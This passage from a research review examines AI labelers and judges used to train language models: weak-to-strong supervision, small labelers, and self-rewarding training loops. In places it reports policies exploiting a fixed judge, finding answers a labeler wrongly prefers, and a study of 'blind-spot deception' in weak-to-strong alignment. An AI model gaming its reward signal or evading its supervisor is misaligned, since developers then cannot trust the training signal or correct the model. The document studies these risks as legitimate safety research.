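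Xie and colleagues found a sharper mismatch when they used their judges to train a 4B policy on science questions. Four were probes, and the fifth was an 8B model that gave written verdicts. The accuracy column below shows each judge's score on the fixed set of science answers. GPT-4o scored the final policies.

| Judge | Score on fixed answers | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 0.232 |
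| 0.6B, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 1.7B probe trained a better policy than the 8B model's written verdicts did, 0.643 against 0.594. Although smaller, the probe was also the more accurate judge. Among the probes, accuracy on fixed answers rose steadily with size, but the 1.7B probe trained the best policy and the most accurate probe trained the worst policy of all. The written verdicts were by far the least accurate, yet they trained a better policy than the two largest probes did.

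Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave scores too close to the extremes. Their training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the policy write a group of answers to each question and rewards each answer by how it compares with the rest of the group. If a probe is so confident that it gives nearly every answer in a group the same high score, the policy has little to learn from, even if the probe would correctly sort a mix of good and bad answers.

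The comparison somewhat favors the probes over the judge with written verdicts, because GPT-4o both supplied the probes' training labels and scored the final policies. Every probe had this advantage, so it can't explain why the larger ones did worse. In a blind comparison by hand, the researchers preferred the policy trained by the 1.7B probe to the starting policy on 72 of 100 questions. They did not compare policies trained by different judges this way.

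The 1.7B probe also needed much less computation over the training run, 2.3 hours against 25 for the 8B judge with written verdicts. The whole run was only about a fifth shorter, because much of the judging happens in parallel and the policy still has to write its answers. Labeling the 500 answers used to train the probe cost about $2.43.

A labeler's agreement with human experts can also mislead about the quality of the policy it trains. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the 30B mixture of experts and gpt-oss-120B both had a kappa of 0.74, but the policies they trained scored 48.9 and 56.6. Similarly, human raters in Lee and colleagues' experiment preferred the policy trained with the less accurate reward model.

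Accuracy is still useful for ruling out bad labelers. The least accurate judge in Zhou and colleagues' sweep trained the weakest policy, and Raychev and colleagues' trained judges reached much higher peaks than untrained ones. But accuracy becomes unreliable for choosing between labelers that are all fairly good. A developer can instead do a short training run with each candidate and score the resulting policies with a gold evaluator. Without a gold evaluator, the developer has to rely on accuracy tests or a small number of human comparisons.

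### The cost of having no larger labeler

A developer whose policy is already its largest model loses part of the gain that a larger labeler would have brought, and how much it loses depends on the task. In Lee and colleagues' work on summaries, the policy trained with a same-size labeler beat its starting point 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with a larger labeler. Zhou and colleagues' policy kept between half and two thirds of its gain when its own starting model was the judge. On short stories, Ye and Benton's same-size judge recovered only 8% of the possible gain.

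The leveling off gives such a developer some reason for optimism, because it seems that the judge only has to be good enough for the task. A 32B judge was good enough for a 7B policy's medical answers and a 32B policy's legal ones. If being good enough is what matters, the largest models can already judge many tasks that people can write clear criteria for. But most of these sweeps used a larger model to write the criteria or supply the labels, and none tested a task at the limit of what the largest available model could judge. The developer of the most capable model would most want a larger labeler for those tasks.

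## Can a labeler smaller than the policy train it?

A labeler smaller than the policy can train it if the labeler has first learned what people prefer. Labelers with 125 to 500 million parameters have trained policies 10 to 100 times their size, with results about as good as those from human labels. But these labelers were trained on thousands of human comparisons, and they judged answers that an ordinary person could also judge. These results provide little evidence on the harder question of whether a small labeler can supervise a policy whose answers it doesn't understand.

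### Weak-to-strong training

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. In their experiments at OpenAI, a small language model supervised a larger one, standing in for humans supervising a more capable model. A small supervisor might be enough because the large model has already learned a great deal in pretraining, so the supervisor only has to show it which task to do, not how to do it.

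For each task, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those imperfect labels. To find out how well the large model could have done, they fine-tuned another copy of it on correct labels and called its score the ceiling. Performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between the supervisor and the ceiling:

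$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as the ceiling model despite learning from imperfect labels.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model of roughly GPT-2's ability supervised it. On reward modeling with the preference data behind ChatGPT, the task closest to AI feedback, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the student and supervisor were close in size. At 10%, if a labeler agreed with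 human preferences on 65% of pairs and the ceiling were 75%, the student would reach only 66%.

Burns and colleagues improved on plain fine-tuning in several ways, including by adding a loss term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When EleutherAI, an AI research group, tried several methods of its own, only a version of this confidence loss showed possible signs of helping consistently.

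The confidence loss did not help with reward modeling, but first fine-tuning the student on the text of the answers, without any labels, added 10 to 20 points of PGR. Also stopping the training at the best moment brought PGR to between 30% and 40%. But the researchers found that moment by checking the student against correct labels, which a developer with only a weak supervisor wouldn't have.

The length of training mattered because students began to learn their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy on reward modeling often rose and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

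Burns and colleagues also tried a chain of models, in which each model labels data for a slightly larger one. The chain helped on chess puzzles, where much smaller labelers had worked poorly, but gave only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modeling.

The study trained a reward model but never used it to train a policy. A reward model that recovers only a tenth of the gap might still improve a policy, since even a labeler that is often wrong can do so.

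### A 125-million-parameter labeler

In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li used OPT-125M, a small model from 2022, to label training data for policies of 1.3B to 13B parameters. They split Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue into two parts, trained OPT-125M on the human labels in one part, and had it label the other. They then trained the policies on its labels with DPO. For comparison, they also trained the same policies on the human labels for the same pairs.

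A separate 7B reward model, used as the gold evaluator, gave the 1.3B policy an average score of 4.84 when trained on the small labeler's labels and 4.63 when trained on human labels, compared with about 2.2 for the untrained model. Over five other random divisions of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67. The reported variances of 0.12 and 0.14 imply a standard error of about 0.23 for the difference, which is larger than the difference itself, so these results don't show that either set of labels is better. GPT-4 also judged the two kinds of policy to be about equal, in comparisons on 100 prompts for each of five models.

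The size of the trained labeler made little difference. A 1.3B model and an 8B Llama model, trained on the same human preferences, supervised the 1.3B policy about as well as OPT-125M did. Even with human labels on only a sixteenth of the dataset, the policy did nearly as well as with human labels on all of it.

This is surprising because OPT-125M agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. Tao and Li tested whether the kind of disagreement mattered by comparing OPT-125M's labels with human labels flipped at random at the same rate. They also trained separate policies on only the labels that matched the human ones and only those that contradicted them.

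| Labels used to train the 1.3B policy | OPT-125M's labels | Human labels flipped at random |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs (60.6% match the human label) | 4.84 | 3.91 |
| Only pairs that match | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Only pairs that don't match | 4.01 | 1.53 |

Policies trained only on randomly reversed labels ended up worse than the untrained model, while policies trained only on OPT-125M's disagreements with people improved a great deal. Part of that gain came from an earlier step in which each policy learned to imitate the preferred answers, which were much better than the untrained model's own. The policies trained on reversed labels also went through that step, so it can't explain the difference between the two groups.

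The better explanation is that OPT-125M disagreed with people mostly on close pairs. Where the two agreed, the gold evaluator scored the preferred answer an average of 2.27 points above the other. Where they disagreed, it scored the labeler's choice an average of only 0.36 points below the human's, and scored the labeler's choice higher 44.3% of the time. In one example, a user asks which vegetables have the most health benefits. The human label was for the reply "Most health benefits, or more specifically, most nutrients?", while OPT-125M preferred an answer that recommends kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage.

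Wu's experiment on flipped labels seems to suggest the opposite, because errors on close pairs did the most damage. But Wu made every flipped label contradict a human preference and treated that preference as correct. In Tao and Li's data, nearly half of the labels that contradicted a human preference may have been better than the human's choice.

A labeler can be better than the individual labels it learned from, because people's random mistakes largely average out in training. Tao and Li's labeler tied with human labels, probably in part because the human labels were noisy. On a task where people made fewer mistakes, a 125M labeler would benefit less from this averaging and would be more likely to do worse than human labels.

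### Weighting each label by the labeler's confidence

If a small labeler's mistakes are mostly on close pairs, training should give those pairs less weight. Afzali and colleagues did this with labelers of 125 million and 500 million parameters, which agreed with human preferences on about 65% of pairs. Their labelers score each answer separately. For a pair in which the labeler scores its preferred answer $s_+$ and the other answer $s_-$, the weight is

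$$w = 2\left(\sigma(s_+ - s_-) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Training multiplies the pair's DPO loss by $w$. A gap of 0.1 between the scores gives a weight of 0.05, a gap of 1 gives 0.46, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91. If the labeler's confidence is accurate, $\sigma(s_+ - s_-)$ is the probability $a$ that its label is correct. The weight is then $2a-1$, which also determines how much a policy gains from a labeler's choices.

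Afzali and colleagues trained each labeler on 30% of a dataset's human labels and had it label the other 70%. The policy learned only from the labeler's labels, while the comparison policy learned from the human labels for the entire dataset. Each score in the table is the percentage of prompts on which an outside reward model preferred the trained policy's answer to that of the fine-tuned model it started from.

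| Dataset | OPT-1.3B policy, all human labels | OPT-1.3B policy, 125M labeler | Qwen2.5-7B policy, all human labels | Qwen2.5-7B policy, 0.5B labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69.2 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| Helpfulness | 70.2 | 72.7 | 58.5 | 70.8 |
| Both combined | 71.9 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Summaries | 54.2 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 64.4 |

Policies trained with a small labeler that had seen only 30% of the human labels beat policies trained on the full set in seven of eight comparisons. In another experiment, 20% of the labels were enough to beat the full set, 70.3% to 69.7%. When human labels were limited, using them to train the labeler also worked better than training the policy on them directly.

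These results probably overstate the small labeler's advantage. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a lead of 0.6 points means little. Qwen's 12.3-point helpfulness gap is so much larger than the others that it may be partly luck. All the scores come from reward models rather than human raters.

The baseline may also have differed between policies. Before DPO, each policy learned to imitate the answers marked as preferred in its own labels, so policies trained on different labels started DPO from different models. If Afzali and colleagues compared each policy with its own starting model, a policy that started from a worse model could get a higher percentage without writing better answers. They also note that larger policies have less room to improve on their stronger baselines.

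The weighting seems to help. With the Qwen models, a milder version of the formula, with weights from 0.5 to 1, averaged 69.4% on the dialogue tasks, compared with 72.7% for the full version. Across both model families, training on only the 30% of pairs with the highest confidence scored 68.5%, while weighting all the pairs scored 72.3%.

Gains are larger in comparisons with Tao and Li's method, but Afzali and colleagues also changed how they trained the labeler. Labelers trained by the older method agreed with people on only about 55% of pairs. On summaries, the reward model rated the resulting 1.3B policy above its starting point only 44.7% of the time, so training made it worse.

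The benefit shrank for the largest policies. On the combined dialogue data, a 14B Qwen policy scored 80.6% with weighted labels from the 0.5B labeler, 81.4% with Tao and Li's method and 78.8% with human labels.

### Where the small labeler's judgment comes from

All the small labelers so far had learned from correct labels or human preferences, so the judgment they passed on was not their own.

PairRM, a 0.4B model that compares two answers, is a popular example of a small labeler. SPPO, a 2024 training method, used it to improve 7B and 8B chat models. The policy wrote several new answers to each prompt, PairRM ranked them, and the policy trained on the results. This is a harder test than labeling a fixed dataset because the labeler has to judge answers from the policy it is training. However, PairRM had learned from public preference datasets, including human votes on chatbots' answers and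 UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, so some of its judgment came from a model far stronger than the 7B policy.

Geng and colleagues, in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), trained an 8B policy on preference pairs labeled without a judge. For each prompt, they paired answers from a 3B model and a 1.5B model and always marked the 3B model's answer as preferred. The policy matched the gains of Tülu 3, an open model that started from the same base model. Tülu 3's developers had used much stronger models, including GPT-4o, to produce its training data.

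The 8B policy can usually write a better answer than either one in such a pair, so imitating them wouldn't help it. It learns instead from the difference between the two answers, and can keep improving in that direction past the better one. The contrastive method of Yang and colleagues is similar, but prompts one model to write both a good and a bad answer.

Delta learning still uses outside knowledge, namely that a 3B model generally writes better answers than a 1.5B model from the same family. Any developer knows this about its own models, and even the developer of the most capable model has two weaker ones to compare. The method should work as long as the policy can still improve in the same ways that the 3B model improves on the 1.5B model. That becomes less certain as the policy gets further ahead of both models.

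### When the labeler learned from different data

If small labelers mainly pass on preferences they have learned, they should do worse when the data changes. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained a small model, either a 1B Llama or a 1.7B Qwen, on half of a preference dataset, had it label the other half, and trained an 8B model on those labels. They then tested the 8B model on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on two other datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

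On familiar data, training on weak labels lowered accuracy only slightly. The 8B Llama model was more accurate than its 1B labeler on all six datasets and recovered between 32% and 146% of the performance gap. These percentages are far above the 10% that Burns and colleagues found, but the gaps were only two to five points, so small changes in accuracy shift the percentages a lot. The 8B Qwen model was less accurate than its labeler on three of the six datasets.

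The results were worse on unfamiliar data. The table gives the accuracy of Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness, when tested on that dataset and two others.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B labeler, trained on human labels | 74.0% | 63.9% | 53.0% |
| 8B model, trained on the 1B model's labels | 75.7% | 68.7% | 54.4% |
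| 8B model, trained on human labels | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |

On Anthropic's data, the weakly supervised 8B model was barely better than chance, while an 8B model trained on Anthropic's own labels got 72.6%. But the 8B model trained on HelpSteer3's human labels also did poorly on Anthropic's data, so the small labeler was only part of the problem.

Le and colleagues compared how much weak labels and unfamiliar data each lowered a model's performance. Averaged over all the datasets and both model families, the weakly supervised model trailed a model trained on the test data's own labels by 6.37 points on unfamiliar data. A model trained on correct labels from a different dataset trailed by 5.22 points, so the weak labels accounted for only 1.15 points of the gap. A developer using a small labeler may therefore gain more from collecting human preferences on a wider range of tasks than from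 enlarging the labeler.

The datasets differ in answer length, which a model could mistake for quality. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. The preferred answer is the longer one in 59% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, but in only 34% of pairs in one of the harmlessness datasets.

Le and colleagues penalized the 8B model when its internal activity drifted too far from that of a frozen copy. This reduced the loss due to weak labels on unfamiliar data from 1.15 points to 0.23, though the total gap was still 5.45 points. The penalty didn't always help. A Qwen model trained this way on HelpSteer3 got 56.8% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, worse than its labeler's 59.4%.

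Le and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of four existing answers, and the penalty raised accuracy on this task by about two points. They did not train policies with the reward models. A policy trained against one would produce new kinds of answers as it learned, and the reward model might judge those as badly as it judged unfamiliar datasets.

### Confident mistakes where the labeler is unsure

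In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the larger model is confidently wrong and its labeler was unsure. A 3B Llama model labeled preference data about harmlessness for an 8B Llama policy. The researchers trained each model either to imitate preferred answers or with reinforcement learning, and ran all four combinations on two datasets.

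Osooli and colleagues measured a model's confidence on a pair of answers by taking its average log-probability per token for the answer people preferred, subtracting its average for the other answer, and converting the difference to a number between 0 and 1. They counted the policy as confidently wrong if its number was below 0.25, and the labeler as unsure if its number was between 0.25 and 0.75. They call the share of the policy's errors that meet both conditions "blind-spot deception", although it does not measure intent.

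| Training of the 3B labeler | Training of the 8B policy | PKU-SafeRLHF dataset | Anthropic harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Imitation | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Imitation | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

In all four matched comparisons, the policy made more of these mistakes after reinforcement learning on the labeler's preferences than after imitating the answers the labeler preferred. One would expect this if reinforcement learning pushes a policy further from its starting point and so amplifies whatever the labels contain.

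The main finding is that confident mistakes were more common in settings where the policy's confidence varied more when the researchers repeated the labeling. The rank correlation was 0.93 (1 would be a perfect match in order), and removing the most extreme setting lowered it only to 0.89. Osooli and colleagues suggest using this variation as an early warning, since a developer can compute it without training a ceiling model.

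I put little weight on these numbers. There were only eight settings, and each estimate of the variation came from three repetitions. The policies also disagreed with the human preference on 47% to 56% of the test pairs, which is about what guessing would give. The probability a policy assigns to an answer's wording is evidently a poor measure of which answer it would judge better, so many of the "confident mistakes" may not be judgments.

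The confidence figures for the policy with the 45.7% rate are also inconsistent. The supplementary material gives a standard deviation of 0.117, but the counts of the policy's most confident mistakes imply at least 0.16.

### What a small labeler can supervise

Choosing between two replies about vegetables takes much less ability than writing them, and a 125M model can learn enough from human examples to help train a 13B policy. If people can reliably tell better answers from worse ones on a task, a developer with a very capable policy could train a small labeler on human comparisons, use its confidence to weight the labels, and check it on each new kind of task.

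This approach can't supply a preference that nobody was able to teach the labeler. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, and people can't tell whether it follows their instructions or is safe to run. A small labeler trained on those people's choices would learn their mistakes along with their preferences. If the mistakes are systematic, such as favoring code that looks tidy, more labels wouldn't remove them.

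The strong model might still do better than its labels by relying on what it already knows. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may overstate this effect. Their strong models had seen human-level performance on similar tasks in their pretraining text, which may have made the knowledge easy to bring out, but no such text would exist for abilities beyond the human level. Future models may also imitate a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's, because learning from human writing will make them good at predicting what people think.

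Nearly all the policies in this section also learned from a fixed set of answers that other models had written. The labeler never judged what the policy wrote after training had changed it, so the policy could not find answers that the labeler wrongly prefers. SPPO is the exception, but it ran for only a few rounds. Wang's experiment is closer to the situation that worries safety researchers, because a 0.6B judge grades a 1.5B policy's solutions throughout training.

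## Can a model improve on its own judgments, with no stronger teacher?

A model can improve by training on its own judgments, but the gains usually shrink or stop within a few rounds. Experiments from 2026 suggest that this training mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do sometimes. If the model judges its own answers poorly at the start, training can make it much worse.

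Methods called "self-improvement" often involve a good deal of outside help. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines the term to allow teacher models, verifiers and reward models, as long as the training loop runs without people. Few experiments remove every outside source of judgment. Lee and colleagues' helpful-dialogue run is one of those that come closer, because the judge was the same checkpoint that training started from.

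### Why judging can be easier than answering

Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than solving one. If a model writes many answers to a question and can tell which are good, it can train on those and produce them more often. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the size of this advantage the generation-verification gap. It is the average quality of the answers that remain after a verifier has filtered them, minus the average quality of all the answers:

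$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J\big(f[w_g]\big) - J(f)$$

Here $f$ is the model that writes the answers, $g$ is the model that checks them, $J$ is the average quality, and $f[w_g]$ denotes $f$'s answers weighted by $g$'s verdicts. In self-training, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and when judging its own answers accepts 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Of 100 answers, it keeps 32 right and 30 wrong, so about 52% of the kept answers are right, 12 points more than before filtering.

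Song and colleagues measured the gap for base models on two sets of math problems, with 128 answers per problem. The smallest models had no positive gap under nearly any way of asking for a verdict, even though they solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew with pretraining compute. When one model checked another's answers, the gap grew as the checker became more capable and shrank as the writer did.

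How much a model gains from filtering its own answers also depends on the task. On trivia questions, Qwen2-72B was right 41.5% of the time, and filtering changed that by less than 0.3 percentage points, apparently because recognizing a correct fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the 7B model gained nothing, although the rules for checking a grid are simple.

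### One round of Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built the best-known early version of this loop. They started with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers, plus 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. Each round then went as follows:

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new requests in the style of the human-written ones.
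2. The model in training wrote four answers to each request.
3. The same model graded each answer out of 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It did this three times and averaged the grades.
4. The highest- and lowest-graded answers formed a preference pair, unless their grades were equal, and DPO trained the model on the pairs.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, and how often the model's grades ranked two answers in the same order as people did.

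| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on human data | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

GPT-4 judged the first-round model better than its predecessor on 55.5% of prompts and worse on 11.7%, with ties on the rest. It judged the second-round model better than the first-round model on 47.7% and worse on 12.5%.

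Length could explain a large part of this, because the answers more than doubled in length and the win rates don't correct for it. In a blind test on 50 requests, the researchers themselves also preferred the later models, but people tend to favor longer answers too. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have been a factor, but their data don't show how much it mattered.

Most of the improvement in judging came from people. Before training on grading examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. The researchers kept only examples whose scores matched human rankings, and training on these raised agreement to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-training added another three points. Outside models also helped, with Claude 2 comparing checkpoints to decide when each round should stop and GPT-4 measuring the results.

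The model improved least on mathematics and logical reasoning, and its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 57.5% to 53.1%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge.

### Training the judge as well

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, no training pairs taught the model to judge better after the first stage. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds such pairs. The model, Llama 3 8B, writes seven answers to each request and grades each one eleven times. It then acts as a "meta-judge" for the answer with the most inconsistent grades, comparing its judgments of that answer two at a time and picking the one it judges more accurate. DPO trains the model on the preferred answers and the preferred judgments together.

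The researchers also controlled answer length. Among answers with similar high grades, they chose the shortest as the winner, and among those with similar low grades, the longest as the loser. As a result, average length rose only from 1,943 to 2,003 characters over four rounds. The table compares this method with Self-Rewarding training under the same length control, using a length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo.

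| Round | Self-Rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

A 10-point gain with almost no change in length is good evidence that self-judging really improves chat answers, at least as measured by GPT-4. An outside judge wasn't necessarily better. When a 34B reward model chose the answers instead, the score fell to 24.6% after the first round.

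The evidence for the meta-judge is weaker. On a second benchmark of harder requests, Meta-Rewarding ended at 29.1% and Self-Rewarding at 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points. When the judges picked the best and worst of seven answers, GPT-4 agreed with the Meta-Rewarding judge on 64.5% of pairs after four rounds, and with the Self-Rewarding judge, which was not trained with a meta-judge, on 64.4%.

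The meta-judge also became biased toward judgments with higher grades, preferring them 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge's average grade rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. Its agreement with human rankings rose at first and then fell. The researchers stopped training the judge after two rounds and, in the last two, trained the model only to answer better.

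Like its predecessor, this model had learned to grade from human rankings, and a larger model wrote its requests.

### Do the gains continue?

If the model in the invented example kept accepting 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, its accuracy would rise from 40% to 52%, 63% and 73% in three rounds. Real models stall sooner. Song and colleagues trained Qwen1.5 models from 7B to 72B on their own filtered answers to grade-school math problems. At every size, the accuracy gained by filtering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, probably because the mistakes left after each round are the ones the model can't recognize.

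Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this slowdown with two equations:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E$$

$U_s$ is the model's uncertainty about the answers it writes, and $U_v$ is its uncertainty about the best answer after it has filtered several. $E$ is a driving force that grows with the gap between them. The gap shrinks exponentially because $\alpha$, which sets how fast writing improves, is larger than $\beta$, which sets how fast checking improves. In the simplest case, where progress stops only when the gap is gone, $U_s$ falls by a total of $\alpha/(\alpha-\beta)$ times the starting gap. With a starting gap of 0.2, $U_s$ falls by 0.2 if checking doesn't improve at all, and by 0.4 if checking improves half as fast as writing.

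Sun and colleagues found that curves of this shape fit several models well, but they assumed the equations rather than deriving them from how networks learn. They also measured the model's own confidence, which can rise while its answers stay wrong. They report that a limited number of verdicts from a stronger model raises the final level by about the same amount whether training uses them early or late.

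*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's own verdicts with an answer key. In the paper's puzzles, each person either always lies or always tells the truth, and the model must work out who is who. The researchers had Gemma 3 4B grade its solutions several times, kept only those with fairly consistent grades, and used DPO to train the model on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions.

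| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| One round, own verdicts | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Two rounds, own verdicts | 74.2% | 46.9% | 20.3% | 43.3% |
| Three rounds, own verdicts | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| One round, answer key | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| One round own verdicts, one round answer key | 82.4% | 58.6% | 30.2% | 53.2% |

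The three rounds added 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points. Even the 0.8 is a generous estimate, because it comes from the best setting Qi and colleagues tried, and two other settings ended below the two-round result. One round with the answer key still beat three rounds without it.

The outcome depended heavily on model size. A 1B model gained only 0.6 points from its own verdicts. A 12B model that criticized and rewrote its solutions over several turns reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% with the answer key. So a capable enough model can do almost as well without the key on a task like this. On general reasoning problems the gains were modest, and some scores fell.

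### Reliability or new ability?

Rising accuracy doesn't show whether a model has learned to solve new problems or solves familiar ones more often. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) tested this by giving Qwen3-4B more attempts. The model had to infer a short text-editing program from two examples of its input and output. An interpreter checked the results exactly, so labeling errors could not hold the model back. The model trained for two rounds on the programs it wrote that passed.

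The share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second, averaged over four training runs. On harder tasks the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points. But with 64 attempts, the untrained model did better.

| Model | Easier tasks, 8 attempts | Easier tasks, 64 attempts | Harder tasks, 8 attempts | Harder tasks, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
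| Untrained | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

Suppose, for example, that a model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts. Its chance of solving each at least once is 34% in eight attempts and 96% in 64. Training raises its success rate on one problem to 50% and lowers it on the other to 0.5%. The average chance of solving a problem in eight attempts rises to 52%, but in 64 attempts it falls to 64%. Training has concentrated the model on solutions it already found easily and pushed out rarer ones. Song and colleagues saw the same pattern on math problems.

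In all four of Strozzi's runs, the untrained model overtook the trained one. The experiment covers one small model, one narrow task and two rounds. The interpreter rewards only programs that the model already finds. Strozzi cites contrary evidence from Liu and colleagues, who found that a model given much longer reinforcement learning, on varied tasks with automatically checked answers, solved problems that the starting model had never solved.

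*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds two controls that most such studies lack: an untrained copy of the model that goes through the same evaluation, and a policy trained by a stronger teacher. The first control matters because random variation can look like learning. When Xu and colleagues tested an untrained Qwen3-8B twice on 200 math problems, taking one answer per problem each time, it appeared to learn six and forget nine. By a common measure of new ability, it also "gained" 7 of the 25 competition problems it had failed in all 128 earlier attempts.

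They replaced that measure with a statistical test that compares results with 1,408 attempts per problem by the untrained model. The test found no change in any of eleven untrained copies. They then trained policies for three rounds on the same stream of problems, varying where the training answers came from and how they were checked. The last column counts improvements among 22 competition problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

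| Training signal | Change in accuracy, by run (points) | Rarely solved problems improved, by run |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers that match the model's majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Own answers that match the answer key | +1.8 | 2 |
| Answers from a 120B teacher that match the key | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

The main limit was that the model could learn only from solutions it already produced, not that its labels were poor, since an answer key helped hardly more than the model's own vote. Qi and colleagues got much more from an answer key, perhaps because their method also trained on rejected solutions, while this method only imitated accepted ones. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that preference pairs helped but good examples alone did not.

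On the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved, even the teacher's lead was too small to be statistically clear. Three rounds of small updates also can't show what longer training would do.

Self-training made the model worse at some problems, even when its average accuracy rose. On 1,163 problems near the limit of the model's ability, the two kinds of policy trained on their own answers lost 88 and 106 problems that the model had solved more than half the time before training. An untrained model appears to lose about eight by chance. The policy that lost 106 raised its average accuracy by 5.6 points.

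### How self-judgment goes wrong

A judge may favor answers in its own style, a bias known as self-preference. Song and colleagues found that every model gave its own answers 10 out of 10 more often than any other grade. This alone doesn't prove self-preference, since they didn't compare those grades with grades for equally good answers by other models. A constant bonus for the model's own style would do no direct harm in self-training, because every candidate answer would get it. Self-training suffers when the judge prefers the most typical of its own answers, so that each round makes the style more extreme, or when it gives so many answers full marks that the grades no longer separate them. The increasingly long answers in Yuan and colleagues' experiment and the rising grades in Meta-Rewarding look like examples of these two problems.

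The second weakness is that a model tends to make the same mistakes when judging as when answering. A model that has learned a falsehood will tend to state it and then accept it. More verdicts from the same model don't help if they repeat the mistake, just as Yue and Vance's panels of judges rejected the same correct answers. Agreement can therefore be misleading. When Xu and colleagues used the majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning, all three runs collapsed into endless repetition. In one run, the vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% between two rounds, while the share of test answers that ran into the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

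The third difficulty is deciding whether the judge should change with the policy. A fixed judge becomes outdated, and the policy may learn to exploit it, as Ye and Benton's policies did. A judge that shares the policy's weights can improve with the policy but can also pick up its errors.

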